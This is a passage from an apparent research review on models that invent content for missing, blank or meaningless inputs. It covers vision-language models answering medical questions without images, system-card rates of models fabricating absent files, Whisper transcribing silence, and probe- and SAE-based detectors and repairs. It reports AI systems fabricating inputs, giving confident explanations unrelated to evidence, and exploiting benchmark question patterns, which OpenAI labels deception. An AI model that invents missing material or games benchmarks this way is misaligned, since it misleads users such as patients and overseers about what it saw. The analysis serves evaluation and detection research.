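| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
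| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The models still scored well above chance without images, so the questions give away many answers. But the numbers don't support the claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. That would require every mirage score to be above 50%, and Gemini 3 Pro falls short on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Its scores on three of the six benchmarks, including these two, average about 50%, so it would need to average about 90% on the other three to reach 70% overall. That is possible, given how high some of the scores were.

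Gemini 3 Pro may have scored low because it relied more on the images, or because it more often declined to answer without them. The mirage score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Random guessing alone would remove about half the questions from a benchmark with five options per question, because the probability that at least one of three independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The researchers acknowledge that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is poor.

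The models do use images, at least on some tests. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, which no model had answered correctly without images, they scored 67–73% with images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they scored only 15–23%, about the same as random guessing, so the images seldom corrected a wrong answer.

### A text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, to see how much a model could learn from the questions alone. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On private test questions, the model scored higher than every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

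Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the benchmark. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written, as well as how common each finding is. Asadi and colleagues suggest that language models can leave such patterns in benchmark questions they help generate.

The comparison with radiologists is uneven because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably weren't. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require the ability to read an X-ray, but not that frontier models ignore the X-rays or use the same cues. A better benchmark would ask each question about two X-rays with different correct answers. A text-only model would give the same answer for both, so it could get at most one right.

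Some of the small model's written explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own or those of frontier models, although the small model had never processed an X-ray. An explanation that cites a shadow in the left lung is therefore poor evidence that the shadow affected the answer, or even that the model received an image.

### Answering normally and being told to guess

If a model only falls back on its learned prior when the image is missing, telling it that the image is missing should make little difference, because the evidence, and so the most likely answer, is the same. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1. In one condition, they asked the questions as usual but without the images. In the other, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and write down its reason.

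The model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the extra instructions in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5, and the same in 2. If the instructions made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments.

The direction is surprising. Suppose the question alone makes three options 50%, 30% and 20% likely. A model that always chooses the most likely one will be right 50% of the time. Now suppose it instead invents an image in line with those probabilities and gives the answer that fits the image. It will choose each option as often as that option is likely, so its expected accuracy is

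$$\sum_k p_k^2 = 0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2 = 38\%.$$

A well-calibrated model should therefore be less accurate when it invents an image than when it guesses openly. GPT-5.1 did better when asked normally, so the instruction to guess must have made it use less of what it knew, or use it badly.

Asadi and colleagues think the model operates in two modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the visible clues in the question. When asked normally, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. In support of this, telling Gemini 3 Pro the benchmark's name raised its accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The ordinary prompt may more closely resemble exam questions in the training data, and so elicit the answers associated with them. The model would still be falling back on learned expectations, but the fallback would depend on the prompt's wording as well as the evidence, much as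 Llama's depended on the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

Simpler explanations are also possible, because the extra instructions changed three things at once and any of them could have lowered accuracy. For example, asking for a reason might have led the model to choose an answer that was easy to defend. Researchers could test each instruction separately, including asking for a guess and a reason when the image is attached. They would also need to repeat the experiment with other models, since only GPT-5.1 was tested.

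People who build benchmarks often use a prompt of this kind to find questions that models can answer without the image. If the prompt lowers a model's accuracy, they will miss some of those questions.

### Tests by developers

OpenAI ran a similar test before Asadi and colleagues did. It deleted the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often models still answered. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports rates of 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

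The improvement didn't last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, this time separating questions that demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, from those that left room for a comment. Anthropic's broader test has 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as an unattached file, an unfilled template slot or an earlier conversation that never took place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives the share of prompts on which each model did not invent the missing material. The table gives the share on which each model did.

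| Published | What was missing | Model | Answered or invented the missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Charts | o3 | 86.7% |
| August 2025 | Charts | GPT-5 with reasoning | 9% |
| December 2025 | Charts, strict format | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% |
| December 2025 | Charts, lenient format | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.1% |
| December 2025 | Charts, strict format | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% |
| December 2025 | Charts, lenient format | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% |
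| June 2026 | Files and other references | Claude Mythos Preview | 6% |
| June 2026 | Files and other references | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% |
| June 2026 | Files and other references | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% |
| June 2026 | Files and other references | Claude Mythos 5 | 18% |

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's higher rate to the strict output formats. A model told to output only an integer can't report that the chart is missing without breaking the format, and GPT-5.2 followed the format. The formats can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points on the lenient questions. GPT-5.1 was given the same formats, and they barely changed its rate.

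The gap between GPT-5.2's two rates suggests that the model can sometimes detect that a chart is missing. If the two sets of questions were otherwise similar, about two-fifths of the answers it gave under a strict format would have disappeared under a lenient one, which left room to mention the missing chart. OpenAI counts every attempted answer about a missing chart as deception, which it defines as a mismatch between a model's response and its internal reasoning or actions. But the test measures only whether the model attempts an answer, so the rate doesn't show how often its reasoning identified the chart as missing.

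How often GPT-5 described missing images also depended heavily on the test. It answered 9% of OpenAI's questions about missing charts but averaged above 60% on Phantom-0. The two tests used different prompts, settings and methods of judging, so a single rate means little without the details of the test.

The results from 2026 are mixed and don't separate images from other inputs. Mythos 5 invented missing material about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic links this to a general tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped the model get more factual questions right. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 invented inputs significantly less often than earlier models in simulated conversations, yet declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. A model can therefore become more willing to answer hard questions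 while inventing inputs less often, although the newer measure of invented inputs is different and also covers misreading files that do exist.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health, and was worse at asking for more when information might be missing. Those tests didn't involve deleted images, but a patient who forgets to attach a scan would also depend on the model to ask for what is missing.

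### Missing, blank, noisy and wrong images

These tests removed the image altogether rather than supplying a blank or noisy one. Without an image, the model has no image patches to process, so all the content of its answer has to come from the prompt and the learned prior. A blank image supplies patches that are nearly all alike. Patches of static differ more, and some may activate features the model learned from real pictures.

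The correct responses also differ. If the image is missing, the model should ask for it. If the image is blank, the model can accurately report that. A blank image might be a failed upload or a photograph taken with the lens cap on. In all three cases, a question about the type of fracture implies that there is one.

Researchers could separate these influences by asking the same questions with no image, a blank image and an image of static. If a model diagnosed melanoma equally often in all three conditions, the diagnosis would come from the question and the learned prior. If static raised the rate, its texture would be contributing to the diagnoses. Researchers should also include a neutral question, such as "What, if anything, does the attachment show?"

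Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples from ten subject areas and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. They sorted images into those related to the question, those unrelated to it, and those that were blank or noise. The rates cover all three categories, and the third combines blank images with noise, so they don't show which of the two misleads models more.

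A wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, may be harder to deal with than any of these, because it looks normal and may contain nothing that conflicts with the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to abstain, which eliminated mirage responses to blank images but left some for wrong images of the right kind. Even when the correct image is attached, the answer may not depend on it, and a reader can't tell this from the output alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image, and looks for signs of the difference in the model's activations.

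## Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

Invented transcripts are easier to spot than invented image descriptions, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty and any word in it is an error. The best-documented case is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people still download Whisper's large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, and that developers have trained several newer recognisers on its transcripts.

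Whisper has an encoder that turns up to 30 seconds of sound into vectors, and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time from those vectors and the text so far. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings and their transcripts from the internet.

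### Invented text in recorded interviews

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each recording through OpenAI's service twice in April and May 2023, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said. They found invented text in 187 recordings (1.4%) and, across both runs, in 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%).

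One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a large mixing bowl and softened butter, and the second added an egg wash. Another person described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". In both cases, the invented text continues the topic of the spoken words before it.

Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% of the invented passages as harmful, based on their content rather than evidence that anyone was hurt. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated a video presenter or sent the reader to a website. The researchers warn that automatic transcription in medical care could produce patient notes listing drugs nobody had prescribed. Their recordings were research interviews, so the study doesn't show how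 often this happens in clinics.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, which made up 41% of the average recording in the first group and 15% in the second. In their statistical model, a longer share of silence did raise the odds of invented text, but a difference that large raises them only modestly:

$$\frac{\text{odds at 41\% silence}}{\text{odds at 15\% silence}} = e^{0.951\times(0.41-0.15)}\approx 1.28.$$

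In the same model, aphasia raised the odds by a factor of about 1.44 with the amount of silence held constant, although this estimate was not statistically significant. Pauses are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

The method also missed some errors. The researchers used Whisper's default setting, which should give nearly the same transcript every time, and were surprised that the invented text changed between runs. A likely reason is a safeguard that Radford and colleagues describe: when the decoder's text is improbable or repetitive, the software decodes the audio again with more randomness. If so, comparing two runs mostly finds text to which the decoder assigned low probability. A stock phrase with high probability would come out the same both times and would not be counted.

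In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings again, and only 12 still produced invented text. They credit updates that OpenAI had made in late November. In a new sample of 250 recordings, they found one invention that had not appeared before. Another group built a modified version, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), and reports no harmful inventions on the same recordings, though the model repeated itself in a loop on ten of them.

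Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through six other services, including ones from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and found no comparable inventions. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them. A service that failed on a different 1% of recordings would have about a 15% chance of getting all 187 right, so the result is weak evidence about any one competitor and stronger evidence about the six together.

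### Recordings without any speech

Whisper invents text far more often when nobody is speaking, but published rates vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.97% for the same model.

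The choice of sounds and the length of the clips explain some of this, but the rules for counting matter too. Three groups tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports the third test. The rules involve two of Whisper's scores: the probability it gives to a marker meaning "no speech", and the average log-probability of the tokens it writes, where values closer to zero indicate higher confidence.

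| Group | Which clips count as errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All clips with any text | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | All clips, unless the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1 | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | All clips with text, unless the no-speech probability is above 0.6 | 76.08% |

If the three tests were otherwise alike, the gap between the last two rates means that in about 20% of the clips, Whisper gave "no speech" a probability above 0.6 but still produced text with enough confidence that the stricter test did not discard it. So a network can invent text even when it has some signal that the input is empty.

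Zolkepli compared different kinds of sound, counting how often the output contained words and, separately, how often there was any output, even a lone full stop. These are the results for large-v3.

| Sound | Clips | Words | Any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone (faint background noise) | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds without voices | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

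The figure for room tone is the least precise, because each clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. The figure for music may be too high, because some tracks may contain singing. The rate for near-silence also depends heavily on whether a full stop counts as a hallucination.

Even when the rate is high, most of the invented transcripts may be short and not misleading. Wang and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the UrbanSound8K clips as "so", and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. Some outputs reflect the sound, as in an example from Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala where Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog". A rate near 100% on city noise may therefore do less damage than a rate of 1% in interviews, where the inventions are often whole sentences attached to something a person said.

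Ordinary tests of speech recognition rarely reveal the problem because they use recordings cut to fit the speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where Whisper either wrote words although a separate program detected no voice, or repeated a token at least six times. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut sound from YouTube, and in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but is cut to the speech.

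### Stock phrases and where they come from

Users noticed the stock phrases before researchers counted them. Healy (2025), in *The Sound of Silence*, quotes a report that Whisper always transcribes complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, one user got a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, dated 2017, and another got "Thank you very much". Romanian transcripts ended with a request to like and subscribe. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) similarly reports that Whisper invented text in four of 16 conversations and ended one of them with a subtitle credit.

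To measure how common such phrases are, Zolkepli merged four public lists into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in the collection. On clips from the same source that contained speech, about a fifth did. The comparison is slightly circular, since researchers compiled much of the collection from Whisper's mistakes. Most of the entries appeared only once in the source lists. Whisper seems to produce a few phrases very often and many others rarely.

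The subtitle credits are good evidence about Whisper's training data. People seldom say "Subtitling by ZDF" aloud, so Whisper probably didn't learn it from transcribed speech, and a translator's name is too specific to be a coincidence. The most likely source is subtitle files, where a credit often appears over music or silence at the end of a programme. This ties one output to one kind of training example much more closely than anyone has done for CLIP's dog feature.

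The idea that these phrases came from YouTube is still an inference from Whisper's output. Radford and colleagues don't name the websites their transcripts came from, and OpenAI released the model without its training data. Koenecke and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. Whisper did that work after it was trained, so the reports don't show that YouTube supplied the phrases.

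There is stronger evidence that another of Whisper's errors came from its training transcripts. Early versions guessed speakers' names and were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues attributed this to transcripts that labelled each speaker by name, and the guessing stopped when they briefly trained the model further on transcripts without names. The equivalent test for the stock phrases would be to train a copy of Whisper on transcripts without subtitle credits.

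Speech can also trigger stock phrases if Whisper is unable to transcribe it. GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic, for which Whisper's output ends with "I hope you enjoyed this video". Zolkepli measured large-v3's character error rate for Amharic at 1.81, meaning the model made more errors than there are characters in the correct transcript. Amharic speech may give Whisper little more usable information than noise does.

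### Why the decoder keeps writing

When the sound gives the decoder little evidence, it relies on its learned prior for text. If the transcript already contains words, the most likely text continues their topic, as in the bread and butter example; otherwise, a stock phrase is more likely. In long recordings, the software can pass text from one 30-second window to the next, so an invented sentence may become the context for another.

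A recogniser without this kind of decoder does better. Wang and colleagues ran UrbanSound8K through Conformer-CTC-Large, which wrote text for 13.52% of the clips. CTC models give each short stretch of sound a letter or a blank, without using the text they have already produced. But the two systems had different training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

Whisper's training data included recordings without speech, but their format may be part of the problem. Each training transcript begins with a marker for the language, or with a no-speech marker if nobody is speaking. Suppose the data included 1,000 silent segments, of which 950 had no transcript and 50 had a subtitle credit. If OpenAI labelled the 950 "no speech", the decoder learned from them to choose that marker instead of a language marker. It learned what to write after a language marker during silence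 only from the other 50, whose transcripts all contained text.

When a user sets the language to English, as Koenecke and colleagues did, the decoder is in the same position as in those 50 examples. This would explain how Whisper can give "no speech" a high probability and then write a sentence with high confidence. The explanation depends on how OpenAI identified silent segments, which Radford and colleagues don't describe. They do say that the no-speech probability is not reliable enough on its own, so they combine it with the decoder's confidence in its text.

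*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) suggests a simpler cause, that Whisper's training included too few examples of silence with an empty transcript. The researchers added 100 hours of recordings without speech when they trained a Swedish version. Such examples should help if either explanation is right.

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the decoder responsible for the errors. Each layer has 20 attention heads, small units that select which earlier tokens to draw on. They switched the heads off by number, one at a time, and the error rate fell for eight of the 20. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it from 99.97% to 24.10%.

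Wang and colleagues describe these as three heads, but they switched off the heads with those three numbers in every layer. The decoder of large-v3 has 32 layers, so this was 96 of its 640 heads, and heads in different layers have no special connection just because they share a number. They also report that switching off any of the other twelve made the problem worse. But Whisper had already produced text for 99.97% of the clips, all but about three, so the rate could hardly rise.

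### Repairs and what they cost

A repair could stop a recogniser inventing words by stopping it from writing anything, so every repair also needs a test on real speech. The table shows results for large-v3, with word error rates measured on clear readings of English audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. Each group counted invented text by its own rule, so the table is better for comparing rates before and after a repair than for ranking the repairs.

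| Repair | Group | Invented text on UrbanSound8K | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off heads 1, 6 and 11 | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Retrain those heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Steer SAE features in the encoder | Aparin and colleagues | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Edit the decoder's activations if speech is in doubt | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
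| Edit the decoder's activations every time | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

Wang and colleagues retrained the heads on 105 hours of sound without speech, with an empty transcript as the correct answer throughout. This removed over 80% of the invented transcripts and barely reduced accuracy on English speech. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the rate of invented transcripts fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech rose to 100%.

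Aparin and colleagues steered sparse autoencoder features in Whisper's encoder as it processed audio, without changing the model's weights. They first trained a classifier to predict which clips would produce invented text, then changed the features it relied on most. Across all their non-speech clips, the rate of invented text fell from 72.6% to 14.1% for Whisper small and from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3. Unlike the steering experiments on CLIP, this experiment changed features while the network was processing meaningless input, so it is better evidence that features active on noise can affect the output.

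Aparin and colleagues report no comparison with random features, so their result doesn't show that those particular features cause the invented text. Damaging the encoder can also lower the rate of invented text. Steering the first layer of the small model reduced it to 0.9%, but raised the word error rate on English speech above 100%. At the layers they chose, transcription stayed fairly accurate in English but not in Chinese. The best setting for large-v3 raised the character error rate on one Chinese test from 9.29% to 59.92%. They attribute this partly to the lack of Chinese speech in the autoencoder's training data.

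Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's activations on clips where Whisper invented text with those on clips where it correctly wrote nothing. They found the main directions in which the two groups differed, then removed those directions from the activations while Whisper ran. This raised the no-speech probability, so the software discarded more transcripts. When they removed the directions for every recording, the software also discarded 10.5% of the LibriSpeech readings. Removing them only when the original no-speech probability was at least 0.05 lowered that share to 2.9%.

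With this limit, invented text remained in only 2.74% of UrbanSound8K clips. Whisper writes something for practically every clip, and any clip with a no-speech probability below 0.05 would have kept its text, so the probability must have been 0.05 or higher for at least 97% of the clips. For most LibriSpeech recordings, it was close to zero. The no-speech probability therefore nearly always gives some indication when a clip contains no speech, even though it is usually below the standard threshold of 0.6.

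A separate program can also detect speech and send only those parts of the recording to Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested this with WhisperX and found that invented text remained in an average of 5.24% of clips across three collections, compared with 4.09% for their own method with the limit. WhisperX discarded none of the LibriSpeech readings and had a word error rate of only 2.67%, so it looks like the better choice for clear speech. Audiobook readers speak steadily, however, and a detector may do worse with quiet or halting speakers. Detectors also make mistakes on noise. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for Silero, another speech detector, on a collection of environmental sounds.

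Deleting known stock phrases after transcription helped much less. A list that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compiled from one collection lowered the rate on UrbanSound8K only from 76.08% to 75.41%. Such a list also deletes a stock phrase when somebody really says it.

Zolkepli tested for that second error with 6,267 synthetic recordings of spoken stock phrases. A Malaysian version of Whisper, which its developers had trained on a lot of sound without speech, had learned to write less whether or not anyone was speaking. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered just 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the model it was based on, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated.

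Zolkepli trained large-v3 on silence with empty transcripts and on synthetic voices saying the stock phrases, to teach it to tell the two apart. In 33 pairs of training runs, adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26, and for 47.8% of the real recordings, down from 99.9%. It recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%.

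That version also made more mistakes in other languages, with the average character error rate over 58 languages rising from 0.305 to 0.398. The comparison doesn't show that the stock phrases themselves helped, because adding them also reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%. Replacing the stock phrases with the same number of ordinary spoken phrases would test this.

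## Detecting meaningless inputs and training models to decline

Whisper usually produces at least a faint signal that a recording contains no speech, but transcribes it anyway. Other models may have similar signals that barely affect their answers. If so, developers could read those signals with a separate detector or train the models to act on them.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (2026), Ruscio and Thompson argue that language models detect uncertainty but fail to use it. They report that uncertain inputs occupy regions of activation space with two to three times the intrinsic dimension of factual inputs. The difference lies mostly in directions that hardly affect the output. When they connected the uncertainty signal directly to the output scores, the models again refused to answer.

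A disconnect of this kind is easy to construct. A language model multiplies its final vector **h** by a matrix **W** to get a score for every token. If uncertainty moves **h** a distance *ε* along a direction **u**, the scores change by

$$\Delta\mathbf{z}=\varepsilon\,\mathbf{W}\mathbf{u}.$$

Suppose uncertainty moves the vector **h** by 10 units, but each unit changes the gap between the scores for "Paris" and "unknown" by only 0.01. The gap changes by 0.1, so the odds change by a factor of *e*^0.1, or about 1.11. A classifier that takes **h** as input could easily detect the move, while the model would keep answering "Paris".

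The finding about dimension is weaker evidence than it sounds. Intrinsic dimension is a property of a set of inputs, and a model usually has only one input, so its later layers can't measure the dimension of the region. The intervention shows that a connected signal can produce refusals, but not that models hallucinate because the connection is missing.

These claims are also provisional. Ruscio and Thompson have since rewritten the paper as *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), and its main text no longer includes the claims. The new version corrects an error in an earlier version, which had normalised the final vector twice. For one model, the twice-normalised vector gave the same top token as the model itself only 16% of the time. It isn't clear whether this error affected the original claims about uncertainty.

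In the rewritten paper, Ruscio and Thompson test something narrower, whether the right answer to a factual question can still be decoded from a model's middle layers when the model gets the question wrong. They counted an answer as decodable if its first token outscored up to eight wrong answers of the same type. A trained classifier succeeded on 27–31% of the failures, and a control classifier trained on random labels succeeded on 10–15%. With eight wrong answers, random scores would succeed one time in nine, or 11%. So in a minority of failures, the model contains evidence for the right answer but still outputs a wrong one. But a meaningless input has no right answer to decode, and the experiment didn't look for a signal that no answer exists.

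Earlier work looked for uncertainty in single neurons. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) selects the eight most informative neurons in the last layer and concludes that some can predict hallucinations before the model answers. The analysis is preliminary. When the best eight are chosen from thousands of neurons, some will fit by chance, so the real test is how well they predict hallucinations on new questions.

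### Probing for mirages

*Mirage Probes* looks for a signal in vision-language models when the image is attached. The researchers asked Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL the same questions with and without images. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as sound if the model instead pointed out that the image was missing. They discarded cases in between.

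Topics and phrasing could give these labels away, so the researchers also rephrased every question four times. They kept pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question had produced one response of each kind. A linear classifier on the residual stream then told the two kinds apart with 72% accuracy for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using only the words of the response reached 65% and 52%. The activations therefore seem to contain a little information that the wording does not.

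Accuracy rose to 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen when the classifier used the difference between the activations with and without the image. These figures are less impressive than they look because the labels depend on the response without the image. If the activations include that response, as they seem to, the classifier may only have to recognise a refusal. A fair comparison would also give the text classifier both responses.

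*Mirage Probes* also proposes that mirage responses have two causes. In one, the model answers from the question alone. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. As evidence, the researchers measured how much the question helps Ovis find the right answer:

$$\mathrm{PHI}=\log p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{"What is the answer?"}).$$

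The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, a factor of 0.66. Text alone therefore helps little on VQA-RAD, which is also where the classifiers worked best. This fits the idea of a false image, which the researchers present as a hypothesis and didn't test by changing activations.

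*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* provides more direct evidence. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with blank or wrong images, and the model answered 45% of them as if the image supported the question. The rate fell to 5% when a classifier trained on the model's hidden activations blocked suspicious cases. The activations must therefore carry considerable information about whether an image suits the question, even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it. But the signal is noisy, since at the same setting the classifier also blocked 38% of the questions with valid images.

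### Predicting hallucinations in summaries

Suresh and colleagues tested whether the features active on a text predict how much a model will invent when summarising it. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model compared each summary with its article and scored it from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). For each article, they recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 SAE features. They then predicted the score from these activations using partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first compresses the features into a few combinations.

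The best predictions came from layer 11, where the regression explained 27% of the variance in scores (*R*² = 0.27) on articles left out of the fitting. Its typical error was √(1 − 0.27), or about 85%, of the error from guessing the average score every time. Accuracy was 73% when the task was only to predict whether a score was above or below the median.

Some of this may come from simple properties of the articles, such as length. A longer article gives every feature more chances to reach a high maximum, and it may also be harder to summarise faithfully. Predicting the score from length and topic alone would show how much the features add.

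The researchers also compared their method with older detectors on question-answering tests. The table reports AUCs and uses layer 11 throughout, since choosing the best layer for each test would favour the new method.

| Test | SAE features, layer 11 | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, free answers (scored by BLEU) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice with one right answer | 0.61 | 0.50 |
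| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CoQA (exact match) | 0.54 | 0.66 |

On CoQA, the features did little better than chance and worse than lexical similarity, an older method that only checks how alike several answers to the same question are. The poor result matters because CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, is the test most like summarising. The lead on TriviaQA is smaller than the variation between parts of the data. The SAE method has the advantage of needing only the input, so it could give a warning before the model writes anything.

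### Suppressing ten features

To test whether these features cause hallucinations, Suresh and colleagues chose the ten that mattered most to the regression and set them to zero at layer 11 while Gemma read each article. In the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary listed Thomas Tuchel, a football manager the article never mentioned, among the midfielders a club wanted to sign, but the new summary left this out.

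A group chosen for its extreme scores will usually look better after any change. Gemma had no randomness in its output here, so running it again unchanged would have given the same summaries. But even a small, irrelevant change to its activations can lead to different wording and a new score. If the new scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the old ones and the same mean and spread, the expected score for the group is roughly

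$$\text{overall mean}+\rho\,(0.91-\text{overall mean}).$$

If the overall mean were 0.40, a correlation of 0.63 would be enough to produce the entire drop to 0.72.

Suresh and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to suppress ten random features that are about as active. They also give results only for the worst quarter. If suppression made the best quarter worse by a similar amount, both changes would probably be due to chance.

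Another problem is that the ranking squares each feature's weight, so a feature associated with faithful summaries can rank as high as one associated with invention. Some of the ten features may therefore have been helping to keep summaries faithful. The score also covers more than invention. One of the largest improvements was for a summary of a story about a boy with cancer. The original summary made nothing up, but was so vague that it left out his illness.

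All these inputs were ordinary articles, so the link to noise is indirect. The regression relied on which features were active and how strongly, not on how many were active, so it doesn't show that the extra features seen in shuffled text lead to hallucinations. A first step would be to check whether shuffling an article activates the same ten features.

### Detectors built on sparse autoencoders

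In their later work on typos, Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of an unfamiliar input in one number, which they call an energy score:

$$F(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

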